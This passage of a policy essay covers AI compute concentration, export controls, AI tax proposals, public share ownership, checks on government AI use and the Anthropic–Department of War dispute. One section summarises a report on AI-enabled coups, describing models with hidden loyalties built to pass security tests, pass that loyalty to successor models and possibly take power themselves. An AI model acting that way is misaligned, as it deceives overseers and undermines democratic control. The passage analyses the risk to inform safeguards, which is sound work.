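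The controls also restrict what China can make for itself. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei this year. AI chips need fast memory, and Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of it as Huawei and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia a 99-fold lead in compute.

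Smuggling offsets some of this. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest in checking where chips are after they are sold. Legal sales could matter more. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make at home until at least 2028.

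### Should democracies hold most of the compute?

Supporters of the controls argue that if somebody must lead in AI, it should be governments that voters can remove and courts can overrule. An authoritarian government with the same compute could use it for surveillance or war with fewer checks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replies that restrictions could hand Huawei a protected market. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

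*Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say the controls speed up China's search for alternatives and hurt American firms. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* provides some evidence for the first claim, reporting that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. But if Epoch AI's projections are right, those alternatives won't close the gap this decade.

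The argument from democracy assumes that a democracy will stay accountable while it controls the most powerful AI, which Prewitt doubts. The argument is also weaker for democracies that have hardly any compute. Brazil's voters can't remove an American president who cuts off their country's chips, so to them, concentration among democracies looks much like concentration in the US. Export controls would fit the aim of limiting power better if the US also guaranteed such countries a supply of chips and limited its own use of AI.

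### What foreign-policy experts expect

CFR surveyed experts on how AI would affect global power by 2035, recruiting them by email from its own members and a network of foreign-policy institutes. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section.

Some 46% of the experts expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Only 10% chose a position near the middle of the scale. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, Brandt and Segal suggest that one group expects better AI to keep requiring more compute, while the other expects a breakthrough that makes it cheap.

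There was more agreement on other questions:

- 68% expected the productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors.
- 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states.
- More than 80% expected fragmented AI governance.
- 64% thought poorer countries would benefit meaningfully only if developers found less resource-intensive ways to build AI.

More than 65% of respondents thought that a major open-source release, or an alliance of poorer countries to share compute, would spread frontier capabilities, which is mild support for two of the four routes. But 84% were based in North America, and under 1% came from each of sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. The survey therefore mostly reflects the views of North American experts, including on what would help countries that were barely represented.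 Respondents aged 35 to 49 were also more likely to expect concentration (61%) than those 65 and older (32%).

### Support that grows with the gap

A public compute programme of fixed size will hold a smaller share of the world's compute each year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute in newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grows at that rate, a public pool that starts with 1% of the world's compute will have 0.4% after one year and 0.16% after two.

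Legislators could instead tie the pool's size to the leading labs' compute. Epoch AI's estimates for the five best-resourced frontier labs add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A pool of 2% of that would be about 122,000 H100 equivalents, and would cost about $4 billion to build at Colossus 2's cost of roughly $32,000 each. If the labs then quadrupled their compute in a year, the pool would need about 370,000 more, which would cost about $12 billion at the same price. Falling chip prices would lower the cost, but a government would still want a spending cap and a source of revenue that grew with the industry.

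Support could also widen in steps, as in this illustration:

| The five labs' compute, compared with the public pool | Support that begins |
|---|---|
| Under 50 times | Free computing time for public-interest research |
| 50 to 100 times | Public funding for an open-weight model |
| Over 100 times | A duty on hyperscalers to sell part of their new capacity to small customers at cost |

As with other triggers, each step would need an exit threshold, perhaps a fifth below the level that started it. The trigger should depend on the leaders' growth and not on how badly the recipients are doing, or a badly run programme would get more money by failing. The last step, a duty to sell, matters most during a shortage because it redirects capacity that already exists. A government that buys scarce chips instead pushes up the price for every small developer outside its programme.

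The terms of access could also vary by user. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* proposes tiers of access that favour public-interest projects, with independent review of who qualifies. Vincent and colleagues suggest that shared datasets could carry a licence that is free for everyone except market leaders such as OpenAI, which would have to negotiate. This exclusion would be similar to the EU's special category for very large platforms.

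### Access without control

People who have access to a model may have no say over whether they keep it. Six of the ten academic programmes that Lavinda examined didn't state how long access would last. A laboratory that builds its methods around a free model could lose access mid-project, or the provider could replace the model with one that behaves differently.

| Form of access | What the user can decide | What others can still do |
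|---|---|---|
| An account with a closed model | What to ask it | The developer can change the model, its price or its terms |
| Time on public compute | Which models to train or run | The agency can reject the project or end the programme |
| A downloaded open-weight model | How to adapt it and when to run it | The developer can stop releasing new versions |
| A data centre with imported chips | What the chips do | A foreign government can block the next shipment |

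Open weights give the most lasting control, because nobody can take back a copy, but the copy falls behind as newer models are released. A data centre gives a government less control than its location suggests. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) traced which parts of the AI supply chain belong to a country's companies and which are located there. Swiss companies hold nine positions, only one of them in Switzerland, while Vietnam hosts four and its companies hold one. Neither a company's nationality nor the location of its operations is enough to give a government control. Europe's gigafactories will be on European soil, but private consortia will operate them, probably with American chips.

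*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes compute that a government provides from compute that its users govern, and puts both NAIRR and the European programmes in the first group. Moving them towards user governance would require giving researchers votes on how to allocate computing time, long notice before any cut, and software that runs equally well on another provider's machines. An agency could include all three in its next contract without buying more chips.

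## Would taxes that rise with size work?

Public compute programmes need funding that grows with the AI industry, and a tax on AI could provide it. Taxes could also slow the use of AI, or limit how much power any one company gains. A tax that achieves one of these aims may fail at the others. Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a post for the Tax Policy Center, that slowing AI conflicts with raising money, because a tax high enough to cut AI use sharply leaves little to tax.

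A flat tax takes the same fraction from every company, so it leaves the ratio between a large company and a small one unchanged. To reduce concentration, a tax has to take a larger fraction from the larger company or give it a reason to become smaller.

### A tax on monopoly profits

The US introduced its first corporate income tax in 1909 as an antitrust measure, according to Tax Justice Network's *Corporate taxation to curb monopoly power* (2022). Law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah wants to revive that purpose. In *A new corporate tax?* (2023), he argues that the reason to tax corporations is to limit the power of the largest, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that a flat 21% rate doesn't suit that aim. He would exempt normal returns, the profits investors need to make an investment worthwhile, and tax profits beyond that, known as rents, at steeply rising rates. Tax Foundation's *Business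 Tax Base Can't Justify an 80 Percent Business Tax Rate* reports that the rising rates would apply to companies with profits above $10 billion and reach 80%.

To spare normal returns, the law would let companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once. Suppose the tax rate is 40% and a company spends $100 on equipment. The deduction cuts its tax bill by $40, so its shareholders put in only $60. A year later the equipment brings in $108, and the shareholders keep $64.80 after tax. That is 8% more than they put in, the same return as without the tax. If market power lets the equipment bring in $150 instead, the government collects $60 in return for the $40 it gave up. In effect, the government pays for 40% of each investment and receives 40% of the proceeds, so it collects a lot from monopolies but takes nothing from ordinary investments beyond a normal return on its share.

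Fox and Liscow (2020) favour higher corporate taxes partly because taxing rents does little harm to economic activity. The Tax Foundation agrees that such deductions reduce the harm to investment, but thinks an 80% rate is too high. At that rate, a dollar of wasteful spending would cost shareholders only 20 cents, and a dollar of profit hidden abroad could save them 80 cents.

The larger problem for governing AI is that this tax is based on profit rather than power. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out in *Sharing the Algorithm* that technology companies tend to report losses for years while they grow. A developer that spent all its revenue on chips would owe nothing, even if its share of the world's compute doubled. The tax would therefore affect Google and Microsoft well before it affected a fast-growing lab that reinvests all its revenue.

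### A progressive global corporate tax

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher rates for the largest companies worldwide. It predicts that AI will shift income from workers to owners of capital and concentrate profits in a few multinational companies. The average corporate tax rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 20.2%, but Apple and Google pay about 15.6% worldwide. Google also pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the US, where it earns less than half its revenue.

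If one country raised its rate alone, companies might just move their profits elsewhere. Brookings' *Taking on tax* cites an estimate that international tax avoidance was costing the US over $100 billion a year by 2017. The Windfall Trust would therefore build on two parts of an existing OECD negotiation.

Pillar Two of the international tax agreement sets a minimum tax rate of 15% for multinational groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue. The Windfall Trust proposes gradually raising the minimum for the most profitable groups, perhaps to 25%. The largest companies would then pay a higher rate than most countries charge other companies, and each country could set rates in between for medium-sized firms. The Windfall Trust roughly estimates that a 25% minimum might raise at least $400 billion a year.

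The other part, Pillar One, would let countries tax some of the profit that a company makes from their residents, even if it has no office there. It covers a quarter of the profit above a 10% margin. Suppose an AI developer has $200 billion in revenue and $60 billion in profit. Its profit above a 10% margin is $40 billion, so Pillar One would share out $10 billion. A country that provided 5% of the revenue could tax $500 million of that. If the share rose from a quarter to a half, as the Windfall Trust suggests it might, the country could tax $1 billion. This would narrow the gap between countries but leave the developer as far ahead of its competitors as before.

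### What remains of the global minimum tax

The minimum tax works through three rules, applied in order. Suppose a group earns €1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring allowances, it owes another €100 million to reach the 15% minimum. The country where it earned the profit can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". Low-tax countries gain little by refusing to collect the top-up, because another country gets the money instead.

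The US withdrew its support for the global minimum tax in January 2025. A year later, 147 countries and jurisdictions had agreed on a compromise, which the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) calls a "side by side" arrangement. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains that, for financial years from 2026, only domestic top-up taxes still apply to groups with US parents. The compromise relies on America's own minimum taxes in place of the other two rules. Countries will review the results by 2029.

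The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* quotes a tax campaigner who says the deal on the 15% global minimum tax "simultaneously waters down and preserves" it. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that the Irish government still expects the tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term. But most of the leading AI companies are based in the US, so a higher global rate would miss its main targets unless the US government agreed to it.

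Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections. Countries have asked the OECD for a plan to keep working on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. The United Nations is pursuing its own plan against profit shifting, but the EU and the UK oppose it, according to Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026).

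The US could introduce rates that rise with size on its own more easily than a small country could. Wamhoff (2026), in *Resilient Federal Tax Policy*, recommends a higher rate for the largest US companies once Congress has closed the main routes for avoiding tax. Equitable Growth's *Combating market power through a graduated U.S. corporate income tax* also supports rates that rise with size, but its proposal relies on international cooperation, including the undertaxed profits rule, from which US groups are now exempt.

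### Would a company split to save tax?

Consider an illustrative tax of 15% on a company's first $10 billion of annual profit, 25% on the next $40 billion and 40% on everything above that. A company that earns $100 billion owes

(0.15 × 10) + (0.25 × 40) + (0.40 × 50) = 1.5 + 10 + 20 = $31.5 billion.

If it splits into two companies that earn $50 billion each, they owe $11.5 billion each, or $23 billion in total. The split saves $8.5 billion a year.

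| Number of equal companies | Tax on each | Total tax | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion | 31.5% |
| 2 | $11.5 billion | $23 billion | 23% |
| 4 | $5.25 billion | $21 billion | 21% |
| 10 | $1.5 billion | $15 billion | 15% |

Splitting can also reduce profits. The single company keeps $68.5 billion after tax. Two equal companies with a combined profit of P billion dollars keep 0.75P + 2, as long as each earns between $10 billion and $50 billion. Shareholders therefore gain from the split if

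0.75P + 2 > 68.5, or P > 88.7.

In other words, the split pays only if it reduces total profit by less than about 11%.

If a company split into two halves that sold the same product, they would compete on price and might easily lose more than that. Halves in unrelated businesses would lose much less. The tax would therefore be more likely to lead Amazon to separate its cloud business from its retail business than to lead a model developer to split into two rivals. Separating Amazon's retail business would remove some conflicts of interest, but the cloud business would keep its full share of the cloud market.

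Splitting the company only on paper would cost even less. If the law taxed each legal entity separately, the company could save the $8.5 billion by registering a second company with the same board. The Windfall Trust expects large companies to try this. As with the compute ladder, the law could treat companies under common control as one, but it would need a way to test whether a separation is real.

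Senator Bernie Sanders's AI bill contains a separation rule for companies that have both AI and other businesses. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the AI company could not own shares in the other business, lend to it or share officers or directors with it. This would rule out most splits that exist only on paper. But the same investors could still own both companies, and a long exclusive contract could tie the two together, so a tax law should probably restrict common ownership and such contracts too.

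The illustrative tax would also discourage mergers between profitable companies. If two companies that earn $50 billion each merged, they would owe $8.5 billion more in tax, and the merger would have to add about $14.2 billion to their profit before shareholders gained. But the tax would encourage profitable companies to buy ones that lose money. A company in the 40% band that bought a start-up losing $10 billion a year could deduct the losses and save $4 billion, while a buyer in the 15% band would save at most $1.5 billion. In an AI crash, the tax could help the largest companies outbid everyone else for failing developers, unless the law limited those deductions.

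Governments may also come to like the revenue. Pond and Lee (2025), in *Antitrust and corporate taxation*, expect politicians to enforce competition law more gently against firms that pay more tax. Steep rates would make leniency more tempting, because breaking up the $100 billion company would cost the treasury the same $8.5 billion a year that its shareholders would save. Legislators could reduce this risk by spending revenue from the top band only on things they can easily cut back, such as extra chips for public compute.

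### Token taxes

A token tax is a charge on the tokens, or pieces of text, that a model processes for a customer. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes charging a percentage of the price at the point of sale. Only final consumers would pay the tax, so a business that bought tokens to run its own services would be exempt.

Cloud companies would check AI developers' token counts. If they couldn't verify a count from the outside, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed, they would inspect the system. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so Brazil could tax Brazilians' use of an American model without needing a share of the developer's profits.

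Consumers would probably bear much of the tax through higher prices, though Irwin and colleagues say economists still need to model how much sellers would pass on. The tax does little to limit concentration, because its rates vary by type of model and language but not by the developer's size. It also doesn't cover tokens that nobody sells, including those a lab uses for its own research, and these could matter most to the lab's lead. People who ran open-weight models on their own machines would escape the tax too. That might weaken the leading developers slightly, but Irwin and colleagues treat it as an enforcement problem.

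A bill by Representative Greg Casar would cover more of the leading companies' business. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The revenue would include some transactions with affiliated companies. These rates would apply when unemployment is 5% or less and rise as unemployment increases above that.

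The bill is a progressive measure, but unemployment triggers its higher rates, rather than concentration of power. The tax would rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI, and it would stay at its lowest rate if one developer took over the whole market while everyone kept their jobs. A 3% tax on all $105 billion of OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026 would raise about $3.2 billion, which is too little to change how many chips they can afford.

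### Compute taxes and their critics

The economist Brian Albrecht distinguishes compute taxes on the stock of chips and data centres from those on what they produce. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), he mainly attacks taxes on the stock.

Albrecht's main argument is that governments shouldn't tax goods that businesses use to make other goods. A tax on compute would raise costs for drug research, weather forecasting and fraud detection, much as a tax on steel would have raised the cost of the industrial revolution. Investors would build fewer data centres, and workers would bear much of the burden through lower wages. Companies would also avoid the tax by relabelling their computing or moving it to Canada or the Gulf states. The tax would raise little money because spending on compute is small relative to the economy.

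ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* also warns of slower productivity growth and lost investment. It adds that AI is unlikely to cause mass unemployment, and that labour's share of income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. By the Commerce Department's measure, labour's share fell by 1.8 points in the latest year, far less than five points but much faster than the average fall of 0.1% a year that ITIF reports for the past 73 years.

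These are strong objections to a flat compute tax as a source of revenue. People who fear AI's dangers could still find slowing it down worth some lost growth. The economist Simon Johnson, whom Albrecht quotes, calls a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation".

These objections are weaker against a tax that applies only to very large shares of the world's compute. Such a tax would barely change a weather service's costs unless its supplier was above the threshold. If the tax counted a company's chips in every country, moving a data centre to the Gulf would not reduce the bill. Albrecht also says that a corrective tax should match the harm an activity does to others, and that compute may benefit others on balance. But the harm from concentration depends on who controls the chips, so it could make sense to subsidise a chip at a university and tax the same chip at the largest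 developer.

But even a targeted tax may need very high rates. Suppose a developer has 12 of the world's 100 units of compute. The total will grow to 300 in a year, and the developer's budget will buy 36 more units, which would raise its share from 12% to 16%. The government now adds a charge of 30% of the purchase price on each unit above 10% of the world total, or 30 units. If the developer ends the year with H units, its spending is

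(H − 12) + 0.3 × (H − 30) = 36,

so H is about 43.8, and its share is 14.6%. To keep the share at 12%, the charge would have to be 200%. The developer could also ask investors for more money, in which case even that might not be enough. A rule that requires approval for further growth, such as the top step of the illustrative ladder for AI developers, would limit the share more reliably.

Gordon and Patel would rather tax all income from capital more heavily than single out AI. They note that in the scenarios economists have modelled, AI reduces US government debt most when income shifts from workers to owners. Taxing the owners' gains at ordinary rates, they add, would reduce it much further. A broader tax on capital looks like the better way to raise money, and it would limit the fortunes people make from AI. It would do less to limit their control of AI companies, since a founder who paid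 more tax on dividends could still run the company.

### Paying tax in shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares. A company with 100 million shares could issue another 100 million to a public fund, which would then own half the company. A founder who had owned 40% would own 20%. Current shareholders would bear most of the cost. The tax also works on companies that have no profits yet, and it gives the public votes as well as money.

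Sen. Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act follows this approach. It would take 50% of the stock of companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that a 5% yearly dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. The payments would total $350 billion a year, over three times OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in August, so most of the money would have to come from other companies.

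Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could sell some shares to raise money. But WinBuzzer's *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill* (2026) reports that the bill forbids both share sales and bailouts of AI companies. High dividends would also limit the leading developers, who couldn't spend that money on chips.

But the threshold could protect these developers. New companies would owe the tax when they reached $200 million in AI sales. A start-up worth $4 billion at that point would hand over $2 billion of stock, while OpenAI, having already paid, would owe nothing more. Some start-ups might stop growing or sell themselves before reaching the threshold. A graduated version could take a few percent at each of several sizes and take the largest share from companies that had become dominant.

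As Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect, shareholders would probably argue in court that the tax is an unconstitutional taking of property. If the government lost, it would have to pay market value for the shares.

### Does public ownership disperse power?

Sanders's plan would spread income from AI but give the state much of the control. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could block company decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

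The commission would have half the votes in every covered company. If it directed all five leading labs, the HHI for their compute would rise from about 2,220 to 10,000. The commission could stop the labs from harming the public, but it could also stop them from competing, for example to keep a price war from reducing the fund's dividends.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. The government also buys from them, taxes them and can prosecute them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the commission would resemble the Federal Reserve, whose design shields it from political pressure. That would help, but a president who gradually appointed four loyal members would still gain a great deal of influence over AI.

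Non-voting shares would avoid this danger by giving the public income without control. President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have indicated that the administration is working on a voluntary way for the public to own AI shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz fear that this will happen through private deals. They call this approach corrupt, because companies could offer shares in return for weaker regulation, and a later administration could quietly undo the deals.

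Legislators could also divide the shares among several funds with separate boards, and give each fund votes in only one developer. None of the funds would then profit from weaker competition between developers. Legislators could limit the funds' votes to a few matters, such as mergers, exclusive contracts and sales to the military.

### The bills in Congress

Most of these American proposals are bills or drafts. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes the main ones from the summer of 2026.

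| Proposal | What it would do | Does it rise with size? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders, S. 4825 | Take 50% of AI companies' stock once | One threshold, at $200 million of AI sales |
| Casar, H.R. 10044 | Tax tokens or AI revenue | No, with unemployment |
| Salinas, H.R. 10102 | Charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | One threshold, at 1 megawatt |
| Warner, S. 5054 | Stop data centres from deducting their full cost at once | No |
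| Wyden, draft | End several tax breaks and tax data-centre operators' receipts | Not specified |

None of them has rates that rise steeply with a company's size or share of compute, and some are very small. The data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could draw 1.9 gigawatts. Under the Salinas bill, their operators would owe about $166 million for a year at full power, which is roughly 1% of OpenAI's compute bill for 2025.

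Support doesn't divide neatly by party or industry. According to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Republican senator Mike Rounds fears that a tax would send AI development elsewhere, but fellow Republican Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

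No AI tax had become law by early December 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the Sanders bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

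## How can governments' own AI power be limited?

Reporting duties, merger reviews and taxes give governments more power over AI companies. A government that also puts AI into its police, army and civil service could become more powerful than any company it regulates. Unlike companies, governments can declare an emergency or send soldiers to arrest their critics, and customers can usually leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country.

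### Why rulers have needed other people

A president who wants to close parliament needs soldiers to surround it, officials to cut off its funds and judges to allow it. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the public. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree within three hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, found that the vote was possible partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

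A simple model shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a plot needs n people, each has a chance q of refusing and raising the alarm, and one alarm is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that the plot goes ahead is

P = (1 − q)^n

If each person has a 2% chance of refusing, a plot that needs 200 people goes ahead 1.8% of the time, and one that needs five goes ahead 90% of the time. Real plots go ahead more often because plotters choose loyal helpers and can replace some who refuse.

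AI could reduce the number of people who can refuse a government's orders by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A thousand copies of one model will probably respond to the same order in the same way, so they provide roughly one chance of refusal instead of a thousand. Whoever trains the model can influence that response in advance.

### How an AI-enabled coup might work

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

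AI systems could have singular loyalties, meaning they openly obey one leader. For example, a head of state might replace soldiers with robots built to obey the commander-in-chief. This could look like ordinary military discipline until the commander gave an illegal order.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might train a model to pass every security test and then side with the company once the model controlled military robots. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

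Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. An opposition party with only public models might not recognise the group's strategy until it was too late.

The report recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, and let outsiders search models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Developers should also prevent anyone, including senior executives, from using a version without safeguards, and several independent groups should have access to the best models. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and nobody should direct enough of it to stage a coup. These rules are easier to agree on now, while nobody knows who would gain from breaking them.

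There are good reasons to doubt that such a coup is close. Armies adopt technology slowly, and they still need people to fuel, repair and load their machines, who can refuse. But plotters would need to replace only the people likely to stop them, not the whole army, and perhaps only for a few days.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI. An AI whose loyalty was uncertain might expose them or take power for itself. That risk would deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and leave no human in control. Even after a successful coup, the plotters would have to withstand strikes, hostile regions and foreign pressure. AI would weaken strikes only if it could do most of the strikers' jobs.

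Elected leaders have also weakened courts and the press without help from AI, so a gradual loss of checks seems more likely than a sudden robot coup. Nobody can give a reliable probability for either, but records, audits and independent suppliers would help against both.

### Rules for buying and using AI

Governments buy much of their AI from companies, so legislators can set conditions on what agencies buy. They could bar police from using a system that obeys one named official or that outsiders haven't tested for hidden loyalties. They could also require two independent models to approve any grave action. If each had a 50% chance of refusing an illegal order, the order would go ahead 25% of the time, instead of the 50% with one model. The gain would be smaller if both models were trained on similar data or if one official wrote the instructions for both.

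The records of officials' AI use that Longview proposes should include the exact model version, and a copy should go to an archive the agency can't edit.

Someone also has to read the records. Inspectors inside the executive know their agencies well but are easy to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An audit office that answers to the legislature would be safer, if its staff had security clearances and could test models.

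Courts and opposition parties need good AI too. If a ministry can produce 1,000 pages of legal argument in an afternoon, judges who read everything unaided will fall behind. Courts and opposition parties could use the same general-purpose models as the ministry without receiving military secrets, but they shouldn't depend on the executive for access. In 2025 the General Services Administration, an executive agency, arranged with Anthropic to supply Claude to all three branches of the US government. In February 2026, on the day the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, it announced that it was suspending them from its shared AI platform.

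The law could require two people from different institutions to approve grave actions, such as mass arrests or shutting down a phone network. Neither should be able to dismiss the other. American nuclear-missile crews have to act together to launch, but the president can order a launch alone. A judge could give the second approval for force used inside a country. Defence against an incoming missile would need an exception, because a judge would take too long.

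### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, began over conditions that Anthropic wanted to set on the use of its AI model, Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a largely undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later an agreement worth up to $200 million.

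In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive refused, arguing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but considered current models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human.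 He also accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

On 27 February, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation that followed was narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

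The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The department's case rested on a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not do this once a model was in place. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the memo's author, was still negotiating with Amodei the day after the formal designation and wrote that they were "very close".

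The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, upheld the other designation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that two of the three judges found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. At the hearing in May, one of the two had called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she argued that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk.

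On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

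### Should a company set such limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain "veto power" over military operations, which belong to elected leaders and their appointees. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank: a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system creates uncertainty for the military. Commanders do need to know whether their tools will work. A company can also change its limits without asking voters.

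Anthropic replies that it knows where its models fail, and that it never objected to particular operations. When it requested a rehearing, it warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The freedom to refuse matters more when only a few companies can supply the technology, because their refusal might then be the only practical obstacle to an abuse.

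But Anthropic's limits were weak. They existed only in the contract, and the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a forbidden use. The department could also switch to another supplier. After the dispute, OpenAI made a new deal to supply it, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

A company should be free not to sell, and the government should be free to buy from someone else. The danger came when the government went further and tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, even for work unrelated to the military. Lasting limits on surveillance belong in law rather than in a contract or a secretary's memo. Legislators could ban mass domestic surveillance by AI, whoever supplies it, and give an inspector access to the records needed to enforce the ban.

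### AI that refuses unlawful orders

An AI system could also refuse illegal orders itself, as a soldier can, which is the idea behind law-following AI. Anthropic takes a related approach in the constitution it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power fairly, whether courts or voters can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution absolutely forbids help with the most flagrant power grabs and leaves other cases to Claude's judgement. Models built for the military may follow different rules.

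An article in Lawfare questions where a company gets the authority to write such a constitution, since constitutions normally limit rulers to protect the people they rule. The legal essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* praises the document's seriousness and notes how strongly it encourages refusal. A rule that AI must obey laws passed by a legislature is more democratic than one based on a company's own view of legitimate power, but it offers less protection if a government first changes the law.

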